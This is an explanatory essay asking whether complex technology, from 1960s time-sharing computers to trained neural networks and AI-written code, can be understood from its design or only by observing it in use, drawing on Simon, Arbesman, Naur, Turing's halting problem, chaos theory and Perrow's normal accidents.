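# Can complex technology be understood from its design, or only by studying it in use?

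## What the question asks

People usually assume that whoever builds a machine understands it. Some writers now argue that software, large networks and trained artificial-intelligence (AI) models have become too complex for this to hold. They say the makers of these systems must study them much as biologists study animals, by watching what they do, often only after the public has started using them. Many engineers disagree, and point to methods for keeping designs simple enough to follow and for testing systems before release. The dispute is older than modern AI, and it arises partly because "understand" and "nobody understands" can each mean several things.

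An early case is the time-sharing computer of the 1960s, which served many people at once by running each person's program for a moment in turn. The engineers knew the components. Yet Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, recalled in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first published in 1969) that most of the designs had serious deficiencies at first and that most predictions of their performance were "startlingly inaccurate". He concluded that engineers had to build these systems and observe them to understand them. He allowed that theory might have made the experiments unnecessary, but it had not, and he knew nobody close to the systems who could say how it might have. He saw no obstacle to a natural history of computers, in which people would study them "as we would rabbits or chipmunks".

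### The machine and its surroundings

Simon treated an artefact as a meeting point, or interface, between an inner environment (its parts and their arrangement) and an outer one (the surroundings in which it works). A clock that keeps good time on a mantelpiece may keep poor time on a pitching ship, even with the same gears. Another of his examples is a motor controller, patented in 1919, on a planing machine. The motor reverses whenever the planer's sliding bed brings a lug against a lever. An engineer who wants to know when it will reverse has to find out how far apart the lugs are, which the motor's wiring does not show.

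The division between the inside of an artefact and its surroundings often makes prediction easier. A good designer shields the inside from the outside, as the makers of ships' chronometers did, so anyone who knows the device's purpose can predict what it will do while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism. People crossing a bridge can treat it as a level surface for vehicles, and its materials matter to them only when someone overloads it. But a prediction needs facts about both the inside and the surroundings, and a full set of drawings supplies only facts about the inside. Simon remarked that correct reasoning adds nothing to its premises, but that "only God can make direct use of that fact". A person with all the facts still has to work out what follows from them.

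The time-sharing machines show how much the outer side can matter. They also show that Simon overstated his case a little. For a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, recorded about 80,000 commands that users gave to the institute's own time-sharing system over 112 working hours. Users paused for 35.2 seconds on average between receiving one response and making the next request. Each request then took up 1.44 seconds of the machine's time, 0.88 to run the program and 0.56 to move programs in and out of memory. With those averages a very simple model, which ignored most details of the machine, gave response times close to the measured ones. When there are enough users to keep the processor always busy, the model reduces to

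W ≈ nP − T

where W is the average wait for a response, n the number of users, P the machine time per request and T the users' pause. Forty users would wait about 22 seconds. If the same forty people paused for half as long, they would wait about 40 seconds, on exactly the same machine. T is a fact about people at keyboards, and no amount of study of the circuits would have turned it up.

So by 1965 theory could predict the behaviour of a time-sharing system, once somebody had measured the users. At Simon's own university, Carnegie Mellon, a team began designing a small time-sharing system in 1967 and analysed its performance while building it. Van de Goor, Bell and Witcraft report in *Design and Behavior of TSS/8* that the team's final simulation predicted the behaviour they observed. Simon was right that some observation was necessary, but a fairly small amount of the right kind made a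 good deal of calculation possible.

### Understanding, and three things that resemble it

Understanding a system means being able to explain why it behaves as it does and, more importantly, to say what it would do if something about it changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Someone who has only memorised true statements about engines can't do this.

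Understanding comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that whether understanding is adequate depends on who needs to understand what, and why. *Understanding* (2026), a paper on how engineers justify confidence in a system, uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that an account need only be "true enough" for the job. Engineers reason with frictionless surfaces and perfectly rigid beams, which don't exist, and a complete description of every molecule would serve them worse. So the makers of a system may understand it well enough to repair it but not well enough to promise that it will never fail.

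Feeling that you understand a technology is a poor guide to whether you do. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who can give an explanation may also be wrong. A popular explanation of why a moving bicycle stays upright is that its spinning wheels act as gyroscopes, but *The self-stabilising dynamics of bicycles* (2010) reports that experiments suggest this effect is negligible.

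Prediction, reliability and control can each occur without understanding, though people also take them as signs of it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) similarly distinguishes between predicting a system, explaining it and getting it to work dependably.

Analysts of time-sharing systems could predict performance some years before they could explain why their models worked. By 1971 they could use mathematical models of queues to predict response times on a system at the University of Michigan to within 10 per cent. The standard derivation of those models relied on several assumptions, including that jobs were independent of one another and that their service times followed one particular probability distribution. Measurements contradicted most of these assumptions. Denning and Buzen reported in *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (1978) that analysts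 were puzzled that the models worked at all. They then derived the same equations from weaker assumptions that an analyst could check on a real machine, for instance that about as many jobs leave a device as arrive at it.

For reliability there is Roman concrete. Some Roman buildings, bridges and aqueducts are still in use after about 2,000 years. Only in 2023 did Admir Masic of MIT and his collaborators describe the manufacturing process behind this, as MIT News recounts: the builders mixed lime with volcanic ash before adding water, and the fragments of lime left in the concrete later dissolve and fill cracks as they form. Whatever the builders believed about their recipe, they had no modern chemistry to explain it with. (The structures that fell down are not available for comparison, so the record flatters them somewhat.)

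Anaesthetists can reversibly make patients unconscious, but they can't fully explain how the drugs do it. More than 300 million patients a year receive a general anaesthetic, a figure that *Windows to Consciousness* (2025) takes from the *Lancet*. The drugs differ widely in chemical structure and in what they act on, and researchers are still asking how they all produce a similar state. *Neural oscillations and memory* (2024) ranks the mechanism among the most important unsolved problems in science. Anaesthetists know a great deal about doses and side effects, and researchers have identified many of the molecules involved, but there is no agreed account of why the drugs work. Such an account would help in predicting what a new drug would do.

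People can also understand a system without being able to predict or control it. Nguyen points out that biologists understand heredity and natural selection, yet living things remain hard to predict and control. So evidence that a system is unpredictable doesn't show whether anyone understands it, and neither does a long record of good service.

### Four ways of saying that nobody understands

Someone who says that nobody understands a technology may mean that its users do not understand it, that no single person does, that no human could, or that no mind of any kind could. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it.

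Users don't understand their refrigerators, and hardly anyone worries about that. Probably no single person understands an entire airliner, but a group can still understand it very well. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* defines collective understanding as a capacity of people who have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the right expertise, can examine their disagreements, and can keep all this going as members come and go. Documents count only if people can connect what is in them to what they know. The definition is demanding, and a company could meet it one year and fail it the next because enough people resigned, even if the product hadn't changed.

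The fact that nobody has understood a system so far is only weak evidence that no human could, particularly if few have tried or the system is new. To support that claim, one needs a reason to think that more time, better tools or a better description wouldn't help. Nguyen raises the possibility that neural networks carry out computations that have no short or humanly comprehensible description, but leaves it open. The claim that no mind of any kind could understand a system is stronger still, and it's hard to see what engineering evidence could establish it. Even if someone proved that a system has no description shorter than itself, a large enough mind might still be able to take in the whole system.

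People arguing about this question tend to give evidence for one of the weaker claims and then conclude one of the stronger ones. For example, if a computer failure baffles the staff on duty, it shows only that they did not understand the system at the time. Their colleagues may have understood it, and even if they didn't, someone else might have been able to.

### Reasoning or observation, before or after

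The title question conflates two distinctions, one about method and one about timing. People can study a system by reasoning from its plans, code and components without running it, or by running it, testing it and watching it. They can do either before or after deployment, the point at which people outside the team that built the system start to use it for its real purpose. This gives four combinations.

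| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | An engineer calculates the stresses in a bridge from the drawings | Investigators reconstruct an accident, working back from the damage and the design to the cause |
| **Observation** | A carmaker crashes a prototype into a barrier | An airline monitors the engines of its whole fleet in flight |

"By design or only after deployment" covers only the top left and bottom right cells of the table. The most important omission is the crash test. If nobody could have deduced a system's behaviour from its plans, people must observe the system, but they may be able to learn what they need on a test track before releasing it. Simon's remarks about time-sharing are an argument for observation, but they don't by themselves settle whether it should happen before or after release.

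His division between inner and outer environments does suggest when waiting might be unavoidable. Builders can learn how the parts will act together by assembling them in a laboratory. To learn how thousands of strangers will behave, they need either the strangers or a good imitation of them, and a good imitation usually depends on having observed real people.

In practice, work doesn't always fit neatly into one cell. Accident investigators can't begin to reason until someone has looked at the wreckage. Scherr collected his figures from a system already in daily use, then applied his models to machines with two processors, so he used observations of one deployed system to reason about others. Simulation is also hard to classify. A computer model of a bridge counts as reasoning, even though it looks like an experiment, because it works out what the engineers' assumptions imply. Running a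 finished program counts as observation because the program is itself the thing being studied.

The idea of a design fits trained neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, less well than it fits bridges. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each stage takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sums and passes the results to the next stage. Engineers choose the layout of the chain, the examples it learns from and a measure of error. They also write the training procedure, which usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. A language model is first trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a text, and later rounds of training favour the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. *Developing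 a Grounded View of AI* (2025) describes an ordinary engineered artefact as something an engineer designs by chosen rules, so that its behaviour is predictable from them. With a neural network, people choose the rules of training, and training sets the weights, of which there may be millions or, as Nguyen notes, trillions. The engineers can read every weight, but they have no drawing that shows what any of them is for.

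## The argument that technology has outgrown its makers' understanding

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, sets out the argument at length in his book *Overcomplicated* (2016). (Complexity science is the quantitative study of large interconnected systems, whether living or man-made.) He has in mind airline computers, stock exchanges, power grids and even the US legal code, which runs to more than 22 million words. His argument has five premises:

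1. Features accumulate. People usually patch and extend a working system instead of replacing it, so new parts rest on old ones.
2. Systems become interconnected, and a change or fault in one affects others whose builders never considered it.
3. The world is full of exceptions, and a system that serves everybody has to provide for them.
4. The original makers leave, and much of what they knew goes with them.
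5. Human minds do not grow to match.

He concludes that we already rely on many systems that nobody fully understands, and that there will be more of them. In *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016), an extract from the book published in The Daily Beast, he writes that these forces make technologies incomprehensible "no matter what we do".

"Nobody understands" can mean four things, and Arbesman clearly claims the second, that no single person understands these systems. *It's Complicated* (2016) quotes him as saying that "no one, whether you're an expert or otherwise, fully understands these things". He also makes the third claim, that no human could understand them, and extends it to groups. *Are freedom and complexity incompatible?* quotes a passage from the book in which he says that our individual and collective faculties are not up to the task. He doesn't say that no mind of any kind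 could understand them.

The word "fully" makes these claims easier to defend but less alarming. Arbesman describes a visitor to a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977 who asked whether anyone understood the whole machine. The visitor was told that "no one understands this machine completely". Arbesman thinks this answer should make us uncomfortable, but the staff may still have understood the accelerator well enough to run and repair it.

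### Exceptions, additions and connections

Arbesman's example of the third premise is a calendar program. The programmer starts with 365 days in a year. The seasons repeat about every 365.2422 days, so after four years the calendar is nearly a day out, and the programmer adds a leap day every fourth year. That makes the average year 365.25 days, which is about 11 minutes too long, or three days in 400 years. The programmer therefore removes the leap day from century years that aren't divisible by 400, such as 1900 but not 2000.

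Time zones are harder to program than the astronomy behind the calendar because governments set them and change them. Boing Boing (2018) shares a list of false beliefs that programmers hold about dates, including that an hour never occurs twice in a single day. An hour repeats when the clocks go back, so a reminder for half past one may then have two possible meanings. Samoa skipped 30 December 2011 when it moved to the other side of the international date line. Someone with a paper calendar can deal with these oddities as they come up, but a programmer has to write rules for them in advance.

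Each rule is simple by itself, but the rules become hard when they interact with each other and with the program's features. The newsletter Computer Things notes that code for recurring events gets much more complicated once people can edit the events. If someone moves one meeting in a weekly series and then changes the time of the whole series, the programmer has to decide whether the moved meeting should move again. Twenty exceptions that can each be present or absent give 2^20 combinations, or just over a million. Most will cause no trouble, but the programmer can't check each one to find those that do.

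Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, separated two kinds of complexity in his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Essential complexity belongs to the problem, and accidental complexity comes from the tools and methods people use. For example, a correct calendar program needs the leap-year rule, but not a second copy of it left in old code. The third premise is mostly about essential complexity, which better programming won't remove. The first is largely about accidental complexity, which people can reduce if they are willing to pay for the work, so "no matter what we do" is too strong for that premise. But Brooks thought the essential part was already the harder one, which gives Arbesman some support.

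Some complexity is unnecessary but deliberate. *Are freedom and complexity incompatible?* criticizes Arbesman for not discussing manufactured complexity, which governments and companies add to gain control, to extract money or to stop anything from happening. It compares some features on modern cars to the tail fins of the 1950s. In a more innocent case described by Computer Things, programmers have to write features that satisfy both users, who want privacy, and advertisers, who want to know everything about them. Deliberate complexity makes a system no easier to understand, but people could choose to have less of it, so it doesn't belong in an argument about inevitable forces. The critic doesn't estimate how much of the total complexity is manufactured.

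There is good evidence that connections spread faults. A power failure at Delta's Atlanta hub in 2016 led to thousands of cancelled flights and cost the airline more than $100 million, according to RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016). It is less clear that such faults can't be explained. Arbesman emphasises the events of 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. He expects more days like it, with "inexplicable glitches". But although engineers at United and the exchange had failed to foresee the faults, both companies had explained them by the next day. United blamed a faulty router, and the exchange blamed a software update that had left some of its computers running mismatched versions.

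In *The Rise of the Kluges*, a review of Arbesman's book, Alexander (2016) recounts Arbesman's contrast between the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* and a series of deaths in Toyota cars that apparently accelerated out of control. Investigators traced the *Challenger* disaster to rubber seals that had stiffened in the cold. In the Toyota case, outside experts who examined the software for a lawsuit against the company concluded that at least some of the deaths came from the unpredictable interaction of several pieces of software, not from the failure of any one part. That conclusion is contested, because NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic fault that would explain the accidents. If the experts were right, they found a cause by studying the design, though a less simple one than a stiff seal.

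### When the makers leave

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the fourth premise central to *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), more than forty years before Arbesman, and returned to the subject in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished programs that rest on a theory from programs that do not. One of his examples of the first kind was Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Unless the program had a bug, a user who thought one of its answers wrong was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, which the user could examine. Other programs were "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers strung together until they worked. He had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon. Teams built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time they were in use.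 Nobody could then say what rules the systems followed, and any large change was likely to break them.

On this account, the lack of a theory matters more than size. Weizenbaum also raised the question of timing by quoting Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals). Wiener accepted in 1960 that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they made, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task.

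Rosenberg (1980), one of Weizenbaum's students, argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is judging and by what criteria. It isn't a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it and far too complex for the analysts who have to modify it. This reverses the usual expectation that experts understand a system better than its users do.

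In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that what is lost when programmers leave is their theory of the program. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is, and can see how best to fit in a new demand. Naur held that documents cannot convey this knowledge.

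His main evidence concerned a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can carry out. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full program text, extensive notes on the design and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the notes discussed at length, and instead would have added patches that ruined the design. Group A saw the mistakes at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

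Naur also described a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The groups that ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finding programmers solved easily.

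These are only two cases, from Naur's own experience and that of people he knew, but they support the fourth premise. They also count against the idea that such systems are beyond human minds, because group A understood its compiler very well. People changed the compiler for years, though badly, so it wasn't immune to change in the way Weizenbaum feared. Naur proposed that newcomers work alongside those who already had the theory, much as people learn a musical instrument. This is demanding but possible.

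Naur wrote that reviving a program's theory from the documents alone is "strictly impossible", but he also called revival costly and warned that the new theory might differ from the old one. The second claim is more believable, because newcomers may never recover what the first team thought but may still build another theory that works. Barn and Clark, two software researchers, argue that a program can have several theories, and that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program. They say that if a theory can be tested only through the finished program, the test comes too late.

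### Code that AI writes

Naur assumed that somebody had the theory at the start. If a person describes in English what a program should do and an AI model writes the code, perhaps nobody does. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that people program, as they write, "in order to come to understand". A writer, for example, puts down "because" and then finds nothing to put after it. Natalie, a programmer and Weizenbaum's grandchild, quotes this passage to argue against AI-written code, since people who skip the programming don't discover that they hadn't understood the problem.

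Oertel (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well people understood code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting a large language model. Thirty-five students, academic staff and software developers took part in interviews and a crossover experiment, in which each person worked with both kinds of code. On average, they solved a comprehension task 20 per cent faster with their own code and found 11 per cent more mutations, which are small changes that an experimenter makes to a program to see whether people notice. But they finished the programming tasks significantly faster with the model's help. Thirty-six per cent reported understanding their own code better than the generated code. Comprehension was significantly lower among participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

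These differences are fairly modest, and the last result suggests that much depends on how people use the model. Programmers who generate code still seem to have some understanding of it. But an experiment of this kind can't show what happens after ten years of modifications, when Naur's compiler was in its worst state. Some of the people Oertel interviewed accepted that they understood less, while others changed how they worked with the model or avoided it.

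If having a theory of a program means being able to explain, justify and modify the program, then whether a model has one depends on how well it does those things. Naur thought that only people could have such a theory, because it depends on seeing similarities that nobody can write down as rules, such as those between faces. But neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, which weakens his argument. Even so, a model that starts each session with only the program text is in the position of Naur's newcomers, and the people responsible for the program would still need to understand enough of it to judge the model's explanations.

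### One mind or many

The fifth premise has long been true of individual minds. In a 2014 essay, Arbesman named the railway as the first complex system that people couldn't understand. *Is our tech making the world too complex?* (2014), a reply by someone who works in information technology, objects that market economies came earlier, and that for decades no one person has understood any complex computer system. If the condition is that old, the argument needs a reason to think it has recently worsened. Arbesman says that the computer has brought us to a tipping point, and cites programs with millions of lines of code and chips with microscopic parts. Those facts show that technology has grown more complex, but not how much people can comprehend, so they can't show when complexity overtook comprehension.

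People also pool what they know. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Arbesman quotes, doubts that this is enough: specialists understand their own parts, but "the big picture is too big to comprehend". With an airliner it often is enough, provided that each specialist can rely on a short summary of the neighbouring parts. This works when engineers have divided the system so that its parts affect each other in only a few known ways, a practice called modularity, to which Arbesman gives little space. It works badly when the parts affect each other by many routes, because then no specialist has the interactions as a subject. (There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can predict from a program's text, and a larger team does nothing about those.)

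Arbesman proposes training more generalists who can talk to several kinds of specialist. The suggestion is sensible, but it is in tension with his claim that our collective faculties are not up to the task, because if generalists help, groups can understand these systems better than they do now.

### Physics thinking and biological thinking

Arbesman advises thinking about technology less as physicists do and more as biologists do. Farnam Street's *The Need for Biological Thinking to Solve Complex Problems* quotes him on the difference. The components of a physical system are often identical, like the particles of a gas, and often interact in the same way throughout, so a short law can cover them all. A living cell, by contrast, contains many different proteins, and its nucleus makes little sense apart from the rest of the cell. Living things also have a history. Evolution modifies what is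 already there, as programmers do with old software.

A field biologist might record what she finds in an ecosystem and study how a handful of species interact, while remembering how little of the system she is looking at. She doesn't try to understand all of it. Arbesman wants people to study technology in this way, cataloguing its bugs and failures, and also to tinker with it. Biologists irradiate bacteria to see what the mutants do, and Netflix engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own servers at random. The writer Stewart Brand recommends "a series of cautious experiments" to get an old computer system to do something new.

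Arbesman regards the two styles as complementary, and recommends the physicist's when people can safely ignore the details. Alexander thinks Arbesman still draws the contrast too sharply. The physicist Newton succeeded partly because he admitted he didn't know the source of gravity, and the biologist Linnaeus built a grand system for classifying all living things. Alexander agrees with Arbesman about humility but would keep looking for general theories. The time-sharing computers of the 1960s support Alexander's view, since a short formula could predict their response times once somebody had measured how people used them.

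The biological analogy supports studying a technology by observation, but it doesn't settle whether to do so before or after release. Biologists watch animals in the wild and also grow mutants in laboratories, and engineers can likewise tinker with a test copy of a technology before releasing it.

### Programs that nobody designed

Hillis goes further than Arbesman. In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, he argues that people now bargain with their technology as they once bargained with nature. In *Age of Enlightenment versus Age of Entanglement*, an interview recorded the same year, he compares us to farmers, who can more or less get plants to do what they want without quite knowing how the plants do it.

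Hillis makes his most interesting claim about programs that are evolved rather than written. A computer generates many variants, tests them, keeps the most successful, combines and randomly alters those, and repeats the process for many generations. Hillis says that it may be difficult to tell what a given line of the resulting program is for, and that the very idea of its having a specific purpose is "probably ill-formed". Engineers give each component a purpose when they split a task into functions and assign them to components. Selection, however, tests only how well the whole program performs, so a line may survive because it helps in several ways at once or because it happens to do no harm.

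It may still be possible to understand an evolved program. A line may have no purpose, but anyone with a copy of the program can delete it and see what happens. Biologists learn a great deal about organs in this way without supposing that anyone designed them. But these experiments may give little understanding of the program as a whole. If most lines affect most others, a complete account of what they all do could be as long as the program.

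Hillis describes simulated walking machines that he says evolved to take advantage of an obscure rounding error in a computer's arithmetic unit. The programmers hadn't known about the error, so they couldn't have predicted the result from their knowledge of the design, though someone evidently worked out the cause later.

Most of Arbesman's examples differ from what Hillis describes. In an old airline system, for example, somebody wrote each line for a reason, even if nobody now remembers what it was. Trained neural networks are closer to Hillis's description, since the training procedure sets their weights without assigning any of them a function.

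### Whether humility helps

Arbesman warns against both fear of technology and awe of it. He wants people to become comfortable with systems they will never completely understand. Julia Galef, who interviewed him for the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, objected that individual humility doesn't obviously reduce the risk. A passenger who is humble about an airline's computers is just as likely to be stranded as one who isn't.

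*It's Complicated* quotes from that interview, and the closest it comes to a reply is his remark that there will be bugs and failures whatever we do. He says people who wrongly think they understand a system will find a large gap between their picture of it and how it behaves. This is a reasonable answer for the people who run such systems, since an engineer who distrusts her picture of a network may keep backups and make changes one at a time. But then the backups reduce the risk, not her distrust, and a regulation could require them of an arrogant engineer too. Comfort might even make matters worse if it makes managers less willing to pay for simpler systems.

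Weizenbaum and Rosenberg made much the same diagnosis but were far less comfortable with it. Weizenbaum complained that nobody was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", because nobody could state or dispute the rules behind it. Rosenberg thought that trusting computer systems made people vulnerable to them, and that this trust was often inappropriate when people couldn't tell what a system was really doing. If they are right, an organisation should sometimes decline to depend on a system it doesn't understand well enough.

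## Why a known design can still behave unexpectedly

Arbesman's argument is mostly about people, whose mental capacity does not grow and who leave their jobs. But a system can also surprise makers who are still there and have the complete design, for five reasons that people often confuse. The design may allow too many cases to check. No general method can answer certain questions about programs. Small differences may grow until they ruin a prediction. Parts that each work properly may work badly together. And the engineers may believe something false about their materials or about the world. These problems have different remedies, and only some of them are reasons to wait until deployment to learn how the system behaves.

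### Too many cases

A branch is a point at which a program does one thing or another depending on a yes-or-no condition. Imagine a program for tax returns that asks 300 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the taxpayer is married or has worked abroad. Like the exceptions in the calendar program, each independent branch doubles the number of combinations, so n branches give 2^n paths. For n = 300,

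2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

That is about twenty billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that tested a billion paths a second would need more than 10^73 years to test them all. Yet the program might be only a thousand lines long, with every line clear. Programmers call this growth in the number of paths "path explosion".

The number of paths overstates the difficulty, however, because people can reason about many paths at once. If each "yes" adds one dollar to a bill, we know without trying every path that the bill will always be between 0 and 300 dollars. Testing is also more effective than one would expect from the number of paths. Suppose a wrong result requires five particular answers, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each random test then has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the fault, and a hundred tests will find it about 96%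 of the time, however many other branches there are.

This assumes that the answers are evenly split. If each of the five conditions independently holds for one taxpayer in a thousand, all five hold for one in 10^15, and random tests will almost never find the fault. Testers can set rare conditions on purpose, but there are nearly 20 billion ways to choose five branches from 300, so they need some idea of which ones to combine. A program gets far more trials after release than a test team could give it, which is one reason faults turn up then.

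### Questions that no program can settle in general

No program can read any other program and always report correctly whether it will ever misbehave. A result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936 rules this out even for the very simple question of whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem.

If a program H always answered the question correctly, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D is given its own text, H's answer is therefore wrong in both cases, because D runs forever if the answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever. So no program can always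 answer the question correctly.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs), not on its code. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

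Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose that a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever book two meetings into the same room. Take any program P, any input x, and a faulty booking program B that does make double bookings. Now write a new program, Q, that first runs P on x, throws away whatever P produces, and then behaves exactly like B. If P stops on x, Q goes on to make double bookings. If P never stops, Q never books anything. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, and the checker would have solved the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties. (If a program that runs forever and produces nothing has the property in question, one applies the argument to the opposite property.)

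Even a very short program can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n, with n greater than 2, and stop on finding some. Any competent programmer could follow every line, but nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until 1994, when Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem, which shows that it won't. Running the program could not have settled the question, because a search that has found nothing for a century might still find something the next day.

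The theorems concern arbitrary programs, but designers choose which programs to write. They can, for instance, allow only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program stops, and they can prove a good deal about programs restricted in this way. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can also be very useful.

Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2^300 possible states. Within that many steps, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever. So someone could in principle find out whether it halts, but there would again be too many cases to check one by one. The objection seems largely right, because Turing and Rice ruled out a perfect checker for all programs but didn't show that any particular airline's software is impossible to understand.

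### Small differences that grow

Some systems follow a simple rule exactly and are still hard to predict. The standard example is the logistic map, which began as a crude model of an animal population:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r sets the rate of growth. With r = 4, two populations that start almost equal soon change in unrelated ways.

| Steps | Starting from 0.2000 | Starting from 0.2001 |
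|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

On average the gap roughly doubles at each step, until it is about as large as the values themselves. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately therefore adds only three or four steps of useful prediction. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. It matters most for machines that interact with the physical world, where every measurement has some error. Engineers can copy the starting numbers in a digital computer exactly and get the same result every time, but a small change to those numbers may still have large effects, as can happen in training a neural network.

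In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its result with much less work than going through all its steps. One of his examples is Rule 30, which colours each cell in a row black or white based on the row before. From a single black cell it produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Wolfram found no shortcut for computing that column, but this doesn't prove that none exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question. Computer scientists had already proved by the 1960s that some other computations can't be shortened very much.

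Sensitive dependence and irreducibility are easy to confuse, but the logistic map has only the first. With r = 4, a formula gives the value after n steps directly:

x_n = sin²(2^n × arcsin √x_0)

The formula removes the need to work through the steps, but it is little use to someone who knows the starting value only approximately. With Rule 30, the starting row is known exactly, and the effort goes into working through the steps.

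Averages and bounds may be predictable even when individual values are not. For almost every starting value, the logistic map with r = 4 has a long-run average of 0.5 and spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1. It also stays between 0 and 1, which is enough for an engineer who only needs to know that x will not exceed 1. Scherr's formula for time-sharing computers similarly gave the average wait without requiring predictions for individual users. Designers can also avoid sensitive behaviour. With r = 2.5, the same map settles at 0.6 from any starting value between 0 and 1, and engineers use feedback to make many machines settle similarly.

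If a program's behaviour is irreducible, somebody has to run it to find out what it does, but they can do that in a laboratory before release.

### Parts that interact

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between parts, leading to events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as parts depending on each other so closely that a change in one can rapidly affect many others.

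Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately, as Downer (2010) illustrates in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of its sociology department is unlikely to bring down its physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled, since a single breakdown stops everything, but its parts interact in a simple sequence that people can follow. Perrow thought nuclear power plants were both complex and tightly coupled.

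His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves that should have helped were closed, but the operators could not see this because a tag hanging from a switch covered the indicator light. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, letting cooling water escape, while another light indicated that it had shut. (Downer writes that this valve failed to open, which appears to be a mistake.) The operators' instruments misled them into thinking the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

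Stuck valves and hidden lights are ordinary faults, and together they left the operators with a false picture of the plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." A made-up calculation shows why he thought such accidents inevitable. Suppose that a billion different combinations of small faults would each cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening during a plant's life. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

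1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 0.63

Nobody could pick out the fatal combination in advance, but some disaster would be more likely than not. Perrow called such accidents "normal", by which he meant inevitable, not common. He didn't think most accidents were like this, and Downer notes that he did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl among them.

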